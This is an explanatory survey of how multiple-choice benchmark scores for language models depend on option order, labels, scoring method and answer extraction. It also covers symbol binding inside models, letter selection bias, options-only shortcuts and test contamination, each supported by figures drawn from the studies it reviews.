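The clearest exception among the large models was Grok 4, which reasons at length before it answers. On M-ARC, a small set of medical questions, its best and worst scores were 11 percentage points apart when the order of the options changed between runs, but only 2 points apart when the order stayed the same. The corresponding gaps were 5 and 3 points for GPT-5.1, and 5 and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure comes from a handful of runs on a short test, so the differences for GPT-5.1 and Claude may be mostly noise. Grok 4's difference is less likely to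 be noise, because adding a fifth option and shuffling the list also lowered its score more than those of its main competitors on another medical test.

Asking a weak model to reason first may not help much. When Hanna and Feng had models reason first, GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU fell from 20% to 13%, but Llama 3.1 8B's stayed above 50%.

The largest recent effects come from small models trained specifically to choose among options. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested five of them on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. Shuffling the options changed between 31% and 55% of their answers, although all five gave the same answer when they received the same request twice.

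Longer lists probably contribute to this, because they leave models less certain. In the same paper, Gemma 4 12B, a small general model from Google, gave its first choice a probability below 90% on 7% of questions with two options and 29% of questions with twenty.

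## Does it matter whether the label or the option text is scored?

Relabelling and reordering the options change the prompt. A score can also change when the model and the prompt stay the same, because testers have several ways of deciding which option the model chose.

### Three scores for one model

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower on MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by Hugging Face, the company that runs the leaderboard, traced the gap to the testing software. Three widely used programs each scored MMLU answers differently. The original program compared the probabilities of the four letters. Stanford's program counted an answer as correct only if the most probable of all tokens was the correct letter. The leaderboard's program compared the probabilities of each letter followed by the full text of its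 option.

| Model | Four letters compared | Most probable token of all | Letter plus wording compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon 40B ranked first under the leaderboard's scoring method and third under the other two. GPT-NeoX scored about as well as guessing when it had to answer with letters, but somewhat better when the option text was scored. The prompts also differed by a few words, so the scoring method may not explain the whole gap. Volunteers soon changed the leaderboard's code to match the original implementation.

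### When the first token is not the answer

Label scoring can record a letter when the model was about to write something else. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the letter chosen by first-token scoring with the full written reply for six chat models. On MMLU, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B Chat and on 9.0% for Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral. Llama's accuracy was 41.0% when judged by its written replies and 34.9% when judged by the first token. As with reordering, many of the individual disagreements don't affect the overall accuracy.

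Some replies began with "Sure", and others were refusals. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but label scoring still recorded a letter for each one. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers changed less than first-token choices when the prompt changed, at least in models where the two often disagreed.

Label scoring can record the wrong answer even when a reply starts with a valid letter. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C", which would be counted as A. They began each model's reply with a fixed phrase announcing an answer, so that a letter would naturally come next. This raised Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score from 33.9% to 72.1%, but Qwen2 7B's only from 68.9% to 69.1%.

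Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a similar failure in a newer model. Qwen3 14B scored between 75% and 77% on MMLU questions with three scoring set-ups, but 21%, which is below chance, when the tester read the letter probabilities at the very start of a chat reply. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. Because it varies so much between models, testers can't fix such scores by adding a standard correction.

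A score of 21% at least looks suspicious. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding up the probabilities of all the permitted answers, a check that needs no answer key. In the invented anaphylaxis example, the four letters had a total probability of 0.93, so the model was clearly about to give a letter. In one of the paper's real cases, the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many readers out of a hundred would get it right. The model was answering the quoted question instead, so the five permitted numbers had a total probability of about five trillionths, but the scoring method would still have produced a forecast.

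Smaller details can change which of two closely matched models scores higher. *Mind the Gap* (2025) changed only whether the space before the answer letter was part of the letter's token. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct beat Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU when the space was separate (82.3% to 81.9%), but Qwen2.5 72B led when the space was part of the token (83.2% to 82.6%).

### Misreading a written reply

Letting the model write its answer avoids these problems, but a person or program then has to find the answer in the reply. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 replies from eight small models and compared the answers they found with those found by automatic methods. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, a program that searched for patterns such as "Answer: C" scored 97.9 when the prompt demanded a fixed format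 and 84.3 when the model reasoned freely first. A language model trained to extract answers scored higher, at 98.4 and 89.7.

The trained extractor had its own weaknesses. One reply explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "B. Africa". The human readers treated contradictory replies like this as having no valid answer, but when Molfese and colleagues made 1,000 of them, the extractor flagged only 1.9%. The extractor also sometimes answered the question itself, so a tester could credit the tested model with the extractor's knowledge. When given one kind of deliberately ambiguous reply to ARC questions, the extractor named an option 68% of the time, and 82% of those options were correct.

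Extraction errors can also be large for bigger models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and their choice. They marked the replies with a pattern-matching program and with a language model that agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, Qwen3 32B's score was 23.8 points lower with pattern matching, which moved it down about 18 places in the ranking, while Gemma 3 27B's score did not drop. For nearly all the Qwen answers that only the language model marked correct, the program found the final answer but failed to match it to the key.

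### Printing labels and scoring them

Most of these comparisons change more than one thing. In a November 2026 study, Luo and colleagues separated the effect of printing labels from the effect of scoring them. They explain their three protocols with the question "Which animal is a mammal?"

| Protocol | Options the model sees | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Text scoring without labels | great white shark, bottlenose dolphin, rainbow trout, common octopus | The probabilities of the four names |
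| Text scoring with labels | (A) great white shark, (B) bottlenose dolphin, (C) rainbow trout, (D) common octopus | The probabilities of the four names |
| Label scoring | (A) great white shark, (B) bottlenose dolphin, (C) rainbow trout, (D) common octopus | The probabilities of (A), (B), (C) and (D) |

The two text-scoring protocols differ only in whether the list of options has labels. Label scoring uses the same prompt as text scoring with labels, so any difference in their results comes from whether the label or the option text is scored.

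Luo and colleagues ran the protocols on 18 open models, from SmolLM2 360M to Qwen2.5 32B. They used 2,399 questions from four tests of reasoning and expert knowledge, including MMLU-Pro. They mainly wanted to know whether a model's success depended on which answer happened to be correct, a pattern that overall accuracy hides.

### A map of models and questions

To look for such patterns, they used item response theory, a family of statistical models that treats each question as easier or harder and each test-taker as stronger or weaker. Their version adds a distance:

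log [ p ÷ (1 − p) ] = ability + easiness − distance

Here p is the probability that a given model answers a given question correctly. Each model and question gets a point on a flat map, and the distance in the formula is the distance between their points. A computer chooses the abilities, the easiness values and the points so that the formula fits the record of right and wrong answers. If a model's ability and a question's easiness add up to 2, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when their points are 2 apart and a 73% chance when they are 1 apart. Questions that the same models tend to get right end up near each other on the map.

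The researchers fitted the map without the answer key, so they could check afterwards whether questions with the same correct answer had clustered. They first did so with the Open LLM Leaderboard's records of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. In a task called Navigation, the 145 questions whose answer is "No" formed one cluster and the 105 whose answer is "Yes" formed another.

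The raw records of another task, Web of Lies, show how this can happen. The model BgGPT got all 122 of the "Yes" questions right and all 128 of the "No" questions wrong, as a model that always chose "Yes" would. Hebrew-Gemma had the opposite results. Their accuracies were almost the same, at 49% and 51%. A third model, calme, got 111 of the "Yes" questions and 118 of the "No" questions right, so it must have been using the content of the questions.

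### Label scoring ties success to the correct label

In the experiment with three protocols, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate map for each protocol. They took each question's ten nearest neighbours among similar questions and counted how many had the same correct label or, for text scoring, the same correct position. They then adjusted the result so that 0 means no more matches than chance and 1 means that all the neighbours matched.

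Across 17 models, this measure was 0.063 higher for label scoring than for text scoring of the same printed list (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095). Including SmolLM2 360M raised the difference to 0.091. Printing the labels while still scoring the text changed the measure by only −0.019, with an interval that just includes zero. The stronger link between success and the correct label therefore came from scoring the labels rather than printing them. This fits the earlier results for LLaVA, whose choices became much steadier when the tester scored the option text, even though the list still had letters.

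The difference is modest and can't be converted into percentage points of accuracy. It may not be entirely due to labels. Luo and colleagues did not correct their text scoring for length, so it favoured short options. Success would then depend partly on length, which could weaken its link with position even if the model's leanings were the same. The interval covers only variation between groups of questions, and a different set of models could give a different result.

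### What the models kept after relabelling

Luo and colleagues also tested what determined the models' choices under label scoring. They relabelled the options and compared each model's choices before and after. With 18 models and 2,399 questions, this gave 43,182 pairs of choices.

| After relabelling, the model chose | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same option, under its new label | 57.27% |
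| The same label, now on another option | 18.86% |
| A different option and a different label | 23.87% |

Fifteen of the 18 models kept the option more often than the label. But each option stayed in the same place, so a model that kept the option also kept its position. The 57% is therefore an upper limit on how often the models chose an option for its content.

Relabelling changed the chosen option in 43% of pairs, far more than in Satla and Nagaraj's tests of commercial models. The models here were mostly small, they had to choose without reasoning first, and many of the questions were hard.

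The models usually kept the option, even though label scoring tied their success more closely to the label. Both can happen because even a slight preference for one label can make a model do better when that label is correct. If a model knows the answer to half the questions and tends to pick A on the rest, it will keep its option most of the time and still score best where A is correct.

### Two models 717 places apart

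Luo and colleagues then returned to the 1,348 leaderboard models and added another term to the formula. It gives each model a bonus or penalty that depends on which answer is correct, such as a bonus when it is "Yes" and a penalty when it is "No". They ranked the models twice, once with the average of these bonuses and penalties and once without it.

| Model | Correct answers out of 5,761 | Rank with the answer part | Rank without it |
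|---|---|---|---|
| A version of Phi-3 mini | 3,253 | 396 | 814 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3,239 | 344 | 97 |

The two models were only 14 correct answers apart, yet on 2,158 questions one was right and the other wrong. They ended up 717 places apart. This pair is not typical, since half of all the models moved 61 places or fewer.

The second ranking can't be taken as the models' true order with letter preferences removed, because the answer part can mix the effects of content, label and position, as Luo and colleagues note. The ranking also depends on how they set up the formula, which requires each model's bonuses and penalties to average zero over 41 possible answers, all counted equally. Seventeen of those answers are numbers that appear only in a counting task, which makes up 4% of the questions. DeepSeek's average was positive in the counting task and negative in all 23 others.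 Some of its rise may therefore reflect relative strength at counting rather than a preference for "Yes" or the letter A.

In the smaller experiment, the adjustment moved the label-scoring order of the 17 models further from the order produced by scoring text without labels. The correlation between the two orders fell from 0.980 to 0.882, and the average difference in rank rose from 0.6 places to 1.8. If the adjustment had removed a distortion caused by scoring labels, the two orders should have become closer. Luo and colleagues caution that the adjustment did not recover the text-scoring order, but they don't treat that order as the true one either. They advise testers to choose a ranking according to how people will use the model.

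Before adjustment, the correlation between label scoring and text scoring is 0.980, so the two methods put these 17 models in almost the same order. The models range from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the scoring method is unlikely to reverse the large differences in ability across that range. It is more likely to determine the order of models close in ability, as it did for Falcon and LLaMA.

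### What this means for current chat models

All 18 models in the scoring experiment have downloadable weights and date from 2024, and none wrote out its reasoning before its answer was scored. The leading chat models of 2026 usually reason before replying, and testers often can't get the token probabilities needed to repeat the experiment on them. We therefore can't use the 0.063 difference to judge how strongly labels affect a current chat model. Satla and Nagaraj's relabelling tests, which used written replies from such models, are better evidence for that.

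The map needs only a record of right and wrong answers, so researchers could also use it on chat models. They would first have to check that the program marking the replies had read them correctly. If the program recognized answers given as a letter but missed those written in full, the map could show a pattern caused by the marking.

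## What happens inside a model when it picks a letter?

To answer the anaphylaxis question with a letter, a model has to compare the four treatments, select one, match it to its label, and output that label. A model that selects adrenaline can still match it to the wrong label and answer B.

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, called this connecting step symbol binding. They gave GPT-3 a question whose options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, and it answered A, for pizza. When they reversed the list, it still answered A, which now meant French beans.

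To compare models, researchers took 100 science questions and presented each one with its four options in all 24 possible orders. They scored each model by how often it chose the answer text it picked most often for that question. A model that always chose the same text would score 100%, while one that always answered A would score 25%, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex and the largest InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, scored about twice as high as GPT-3.

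Models that were better at matching each letter to its answer option also gained more from label scoring. On the full set of 500 science questions, switching from the best form of text scoring to label scoring lowered GPT-3's score from 57.4% to 41.4% and raised Codex's from 65.6% to 83.0%.

This test can't isolate binding, because a model that hasn't learned the answer may also change its choice when the order changes. Later researchers therefore used questions that need no knowledge.

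### Binding without knowledge

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a family of Google DeepMind models. They showed the models a fragment of text and asked which of four options matched it. The model with 70 billion parameters (70B) did well, but the 1B and 7B models did no better than chance. The two small models gave each of the four letters about 25% probability, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not how to find the right one. On MMLU, the 7B model scored 26% with label scoring and 32% with text scoring, which suggests that it had some knowledge it could not express as a letter.

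*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours. Without the list of options, every model could write the colour correctly. With the list, Olmo 7B, an open model, was near chance after 80,000 training steps and near 100% after 100,000. Many finished models answered almost all the colour questions correctly but did far worse on MMLU, so most of their MMLU errors probably came from the difficulty of the questions rather than a general inability to link answers to their letters.

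### From the options to the letter

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in its text, and a stack of layers updates these lists one layer at a time. Each layer contains small units called attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. When a head draws heavily on a particular token, researchers say it attends to that token. The rest of the layer processes each token separately.

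Researchers can test what a part of the model does with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts with different correct letters, then copy the numbers from that part in the first run into the same part in the second. If the answer switches to the letter from the first run, that part helps determine the letter.

Lieberum and colleagues looked for such parts in Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. They used six MMLU subjects on which the model did particularly well. They found that 32 attention heads and 13 of the units that process tokens separately accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. When they replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a run on a different question, the model usually gave that question's correct letter.

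Some of these heads attend to the label of the correct option and copy it to the output. Other heads attend to the options' wording and pass on information about which option is correct. The researchers suspected that the label-copying heads identify the correct label by its position, as something like "the third item in the list". To test this, they built a simplified version of the heads from questions labelled A to D and tried it on questions labelled with random capitals such as O, E, B and P. The simplified version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance, so the heads seem to use both the order of the list and the particular letters.

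Wiegreffe and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed only in the position of the correct option. They patched Olmo 7B Instruct one layer at a time, copying the final token's numbers from one prompt's run into the other's. Doing this at layer 24 of 32 switched the answer to the other letter, and a single attention head caused the switch. Later layers mostly raised the probability of the letter already selected.

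The researchers then replaced A to D with Q, Z, R and X. To see how the answer developed, they converted the numbers at each layer into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. Olmo at first favoured letters from A to D, although none of them was in the prompt, and switched to the right symbol only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made a similar late switch. Olmo did not favour A to D first when the options were labelled 1 to 4. The researchers tentatively suggest that layer 24 determines the position of the answer and layer 29 determines the symbol printed there.

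Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a similar sequence in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They trained simple classifiers to predict the winning option from each model's internal numbers at different points in the prompt. Right after the last option, a classifier could already identify the winner. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the options in place, that classifier could still identify the winner's position but not its letter. Classifiers could identify the letter only around the closing "Answer:". On the anaphylaxis question, such a model would select the third option first and then the letter C.

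The classifiers had found a signal just after the last option, but patching it there barely affected the answer, while patching it at the very last token had a large effect. The early signal may therefore reflect the model's choice without directly controlling the letter.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They took factual questions that the models answered correctly and added a persuasive passage that made them switch to a particular wrong option. They then restored parts of the model to their state in the original run. Restoring a few attention heads in the middle layers had most of the effect. For the most important head in Llama 3, restoring its whole output raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 47 percentage points, and restoring only its attention pattern raised it by 42. The head seems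 to copy whichever option it attends to, so the judgement about which option is best must come mostly from other parts of the model.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that intervening on the heads whose output best predicted a model's preferred answer did not consistently have more effect than intervening on random heads. The paper concludes that the preference was probably spread over many heads. This doesn't directly contradict Sun and colleagues, who selected heads by their effect on the answer, because a head can reflect a choice without influencing it.

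### Why would a model prefer one letter?

These studies mostly explain how models find the right letter. Selection bias is the tendency to choose some labels or positions more often than the content warrants. Researchers have proposed four main explanations: a model may give some letters a higher probability whatever the options are, link letters only weakly to their options, pay more attention to some positions, or have learned habits from exam questions. More than one can apply to the same model.

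**Unequal letter probabilities** are the explanation with the most direct evidence, at least for small models. Zheng and colleagues favoured it because removing the letters usually reduced the bias and shuffling them did not. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) looked for the source of the bias inside GPT-2. They used only questions whose correct answer was not A, yet GPT-2 Large chose A on 97.6% of the ARC-Challenge questions. It also tended to choose A when the questions consisted of random words.

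Li and Gao traced the preference for A mainly to a few components in late layers that raise the probability of that letter. In GPT-2 Small, one of these components also raises the probability of "The", "This" and "There". Part of the preference may therefore be unrelated to exams and come from "A" being a common first word in sentences.

Editing these components often raised accuracy to nearly 100%, but that figure is misleading. The correct answer was never A, and the edit both weakened the push towards A and added a push towards the correct letters. The result shows that these components can control which letter a model picks, but not that the edited models chose answers by their content.

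In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a source of bias in the late layers of a newer model, Llama 3 8B, which favoured D. They shuffled the options and compared the model's internal numbers when it answered correctly and incorrectly. The difference was largest in the final layers. They then zeroed 32 rows of the matrix that turns the last layer's numbers into token scores. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 52.3% to 56.7%, and the model spread its answers more evenly over the letters. The same method had almost no effect on Mistral 7B, even on MMLU questions, where Mistral had a clear bias.

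Choi and colleagues also found that the preference for particular letters was stronger among wrong answers. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because correct answers have to match the answer key, which used the letters about equally.

Results also vary in reward models, which developers use to score other models' replies during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an attempt to remove the internal signals for "the answer is at A", "at B" and so on from five reward models. On MMLU, RStd fell from 15.0 to 7.7 in one model and from 5.3 to 4.2 in another, but it did not fall in the other three. The test did not separate letter from position, so either could have caused the bias.

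In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that selection bias persisted even after they trained models on multiple-choice questions. They attributed it to weak binding between each option's letter and its content. When they also trained the models on the wording of the options, the bias fell significantly.

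Weak binding can explain why a model misses the right option, but not why it then picks D rather than B. That requires another cause, such as a higher probability for D. Weak binding also can't easily explain bias in models that get nearly all the colour questions right, unless binding gets worse on harder questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the scores of the competing letters were closer together on tests that were harder for a model, even when it answered correctly. A small preference for one letter could then change the answer, which fits the earlier finding that order matters most when a model is unsure.

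Li and Gao found attention heads in GPT-2 that attended more to A than to the correct letter. Swapping the attention that one head in GPT-2 Medium gave to the two letters raised accuracy by about 91 percentage points on a simple grammar task, but by only about 1 point on CommonsenseQA. Since A always came first, the heads could have been responding to either the letter or its position.

The best evidence that position has its own effect is still that some models' choices depend on the order of the options even when the options have no letters. The internal studies suggest how this could happen. If a model first represents its choice as "the third option", anything that draws attention to the third position could affect the answer. But Wong and colleagues did not measure position bias, so they don't show that this happens.

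The choice of labels may affect attention too. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that accuracy was higher with sets of labels that certain attention heads separated more clearly. This is a correlation, and the heads may have reflected the model's confidence.

**Habits from exam data.** A model could learn to favour C if C is the correct answer more often than other letters in the exams it trains on. This explanation is plausible but has the weakest evidence of the four, and it can't by itself explain why Llama models trained on the same data favoured different letters.

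Models pick up such patterns from the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 30B avoided C when the prompt had no worked examples but favoured C when it had five. Nowak and colleagues saw a much stronger effect with their meaningless questions when the answer was in the same position in every worked example. Models could learn similar patterns in training, but neither experiment tested that.

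Models also place the correct answers unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions themselves, according to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026). They may be copying a pattern from exams, or they may have a general preference for certain letters. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions with different answer keys and see whether they came to favour different letters.

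### Models that reason before they answer

Most of the models in these internal studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest, Chinchilla 70B, dates from 2022. The models also generally chose a letter without writing out any reasoning first. A model that does reason in writing may already have written that the patient needs adrenaline and that adrenaline is option C before it gives its answer. It would then only have to copy the letter from its own text, which may be much easier than finding it in the original list.

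Reasoning has had mixed effects on selection bias in older and smaller models. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to think step by step, its RStd fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU and stayed about the same on ARC-Challenge. Choi and colleagues found a much larger benefit for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, where reasoning raised accuracy from 52.3% to 66.2%. It also reduced the difference between the spread of the model's answers and that of the answer key from 0.494 to 0.050, where zero means no difference.

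Satla and Nagaraj found that answer labels and order had almost no effect on o3 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI has not released the weights of these models, so outside researchers can't use activation patching to find out why.

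## Can a model find the right option without working out the answer?

Suppose a tester deletes the anaphylaxis question and shows only its four options: oral antihistamine, oxygen, intramuscular adrenaline and intravenous corticosteroid. A doctor could probably still pick the right one, because these treatments suggest a severe allergic reaction, for which adrenaline is given first. On other questions, someone who knew no medicine might be able to pick the right option from a superficial clue such as its length.

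Relabelling and reordering the options don't detect clues of this kind. A model that chose adrenaline in every order would look stable even if it didn't use the question.

### Hiding the question

In an options-only test, the model sees the options but not the question. If the options contained no clues to the answer, the model would do no better than guessing. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran this test on four open models, including Llama 2 70B. They used MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

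In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the models scored higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Llama 2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which endings were correct.

Balepur and colleagues also had the models judge each option alone as true or false. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing the options. In another test, Llama 2 wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. The researchers examined 43 ARC-Challenge cases in which this led to the correct option and the invented question made sense. In 42% of them, the invented question had the same meaning as the hidden original.

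Newer open models did better than older ones when shown only the answer options. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, tested 17 of them on six English and Chinese tests. Qwen2 72B scored 48.8% on MMLU from the options alone, compared with 82.7% when it also saw the question. InternLM2.5 7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag from the options alone, compared with 89.2% normally. In subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options tend to look alike, options-only scores were close to chance.

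Nearly all the models kept more than half of their normal MMLU score, but a model that normally scores 50% would keep half of that by guessing.

### Do the clues matter when the question is visible?

A high options-only score shows that the options contain clues, but a model may not rely on those clues when it can read the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but have different correct answers. A model that ignored the questions would score about 50%.

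They built 820 such questions from six tests of science and everyday knowledge. Twelve open models ranked in nearly the same order on these questions as on the original tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, so none of them ranked high mainly because of clues in the options. But the ranking would also have stayed the same if every model had relied on clues to a similar degree, so we can't infer from the experiment how much the clues raised scores overall.

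Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, measured the influence of the options on individual answers. They took the two options a model scored highest and divided the gap between them into two parts:

gap with the question = gap without the question + change caused by the question

Suppose adrenaline leads oxygen by 1.5 units of log-probability when the question is included and by 1.0 when it is left blank. The question adds only 0.5 to the 1.0 that comes from the options alone, so the options count as the stronger influence. By this definition, the options outweighed the question in roughly 20% to 40% of answers when the prompt listed the options, and in 50% to 60% when it didn't.

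In this example, the question still made the model more confident in the right answer. But the measure also counts cases where the question favoured oxygen and the model's existing preference for adrenaline outweighed it. The percentages therefore combine harmless cases with real failures to use the question.

### Models that reason over the options

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 questions from each of three tests. All twelve did better than guessing when they saw only the answer options, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC this way. Reasoning significantly raised scores in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can also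 look for the clues it mentions.

The researchers then studied 180 replies that models gave when shown only the answer options to ARC questions. Some relied on a shallow clue, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

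One question asks which object could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only object that didn't belong in a kitchen. When a gas stove replaced the engine, Gemini chose the bottle.

A model's written reasoning may not show how it chose its answer. As a partial check, Balepur and colleagues planted clues such as duplicated options, and the written reasoning mentioned them.

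Options can help even more when the question is visible. If a question asks which number x satisfies x³ + x = 130 and the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6, a model can try each one. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from having options. They ran 27 models on 15 tests and varied what the models saw before reasoning.

| What the model receives | What it can use while reasoning |
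|---|---|
| Options only | The options |
| Question only | The question |
| Question and options together | Both |
| Question first, options afterwards | The question, until the options appear |
| Question and options, with "No other option is correct" replacing one of them | Both, but the correct answer may be missing |

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had no options. The paper reports even larger gains for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options, so it could gain at most 23 points and must have gained less than these other models.

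Some improvement is inevitable, because a model that doesn't know the answer can guess among the options. Raman and colleagues therefore calculated the score to expect from knowledge and guessing alone:

expected score = score without options + (1 − score without options) ÷ number of options

A model that can answer 60% of questions without seeing the options should score 70% when given four options, if it guesses randomly on the rest. If it scores 90%, the other 20 points come from using the options in some way that works better than random guessing. Nearly every model beat the score expected from random guessing.

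By this measure, reasoning models generally gained the most, and the three models with the largest gains all had fewer than 14 billion parameters. The small models' lead is partly a ceiling effect. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so those that scored lower without options had more room to improve.

A reasoning model got some questions right with options but wrong without them. Choosing the option closest to the result of a wrong calculation explained only about 23% of these cases. Marking may explain some of the rest, because the program that checked the answers given without options counted a number as wrong if it had too many digits and the extra ones were incorrect. This can't happen when the model picks from a list.

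When models did all their reasoning before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to how well they answered without options. This is hard to arrange with reasoning models, because most of them start reasoning again when they see the options.

Making the wrong options harder didn't reliably solve the problem. When given the options without the question, reasoning models found more usable clues in the ten-option lists of MMLU-Pro than other models found in the four-option lists of MMLU. The 2026 conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that a model's wrong choice is often a misleading guide to the mistake it made.

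### Memorised questions and answer keys

The question may also have appeared in the model's training text. MMLU and MedQA are public, so their questions and answer keys can end up there, a problem researchers call contamination. A model could have memorized that the answer was C, that it was "intramuscular adrenaline", or that adrenaline was the right choice from that set of four options.

Reordering the options reveals whether a model has memorized the letter of the correct answer, just as it reveals whether the model prefers a particular letter. Balepur and colleagues tested for memorized letters differently, by showing four models each question with the correct answer beside all four letters, or with nothing beside any of them. Only a memory of the letter could help, and the models did barely better than the baseline.

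Cao and colleagues argue that models succeed without the question mainly because they remember the wording of the options. Shuffling the options can't reveal this, because the wording moves with each option, and it barely changed the average options-only score on ARC-Challenge (38.4% before and 38.2% after). But when they replaced the three wrong options with wrong options from other questions, Qwen2 72B's score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%.

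They also trained Llama 2 7B on the questions from 15 MMLU subjects. Its options-only score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% in those subjects, but only from 27.7% to 36.5% in 15 other subjects. Memorising questions can therefore produce high options-only scores.

This is weaker evidence about the 17 models in the main study, because the researchers couldn't check what those models had seen in training. Replacing the wrong options also removes hints about the missing question. When adrenaline is listed beside three unrelated answers, the options no longer suggest that the question is about anaphylaxis. Qwen2 may therefore have done worse partly because it could no longer infer the question, not just because it no longer recognized options it had memorized.

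According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), translation can hide memorised questions from contamination tests that use only English. The paper's method reorders the options and compares a model's answers across languages, but the paper presents the results as signs of contamination rather than proof.

A more drastic method is to remove the correct answer. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced it with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct option. A model that remembers the original answer can no longer select it and has to reject every other option. The study covered 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public.

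| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Private exam, original | Private exam, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 84% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |

These figures are for MMLU in English and the private exam in Spanish, the original language of each. Across all the models, the average loss was 57% of the original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the larger loss on the public test as a sign of memorisation.

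Memorisation may be one cause, but the models also lost half their accuracy on questions they are very unlikely to have seen, and memorised questions can't explain most of that loss. A model should also be less likely to have memorised a translated question, so if memorisation were the main cause, removing the correct answer should reduce accuracy less on translated questions. But the average loss was slightly larger in the translated version of both tests. In a 2026 summary of the later journal version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, the same researchers describe the effects of contamination as only partial.

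GPT-3.5's score of 9% is well below chance, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests a reason in its title. If a model looks for the best of the specific answers, it will rarely choose an option that means they are all wrong.

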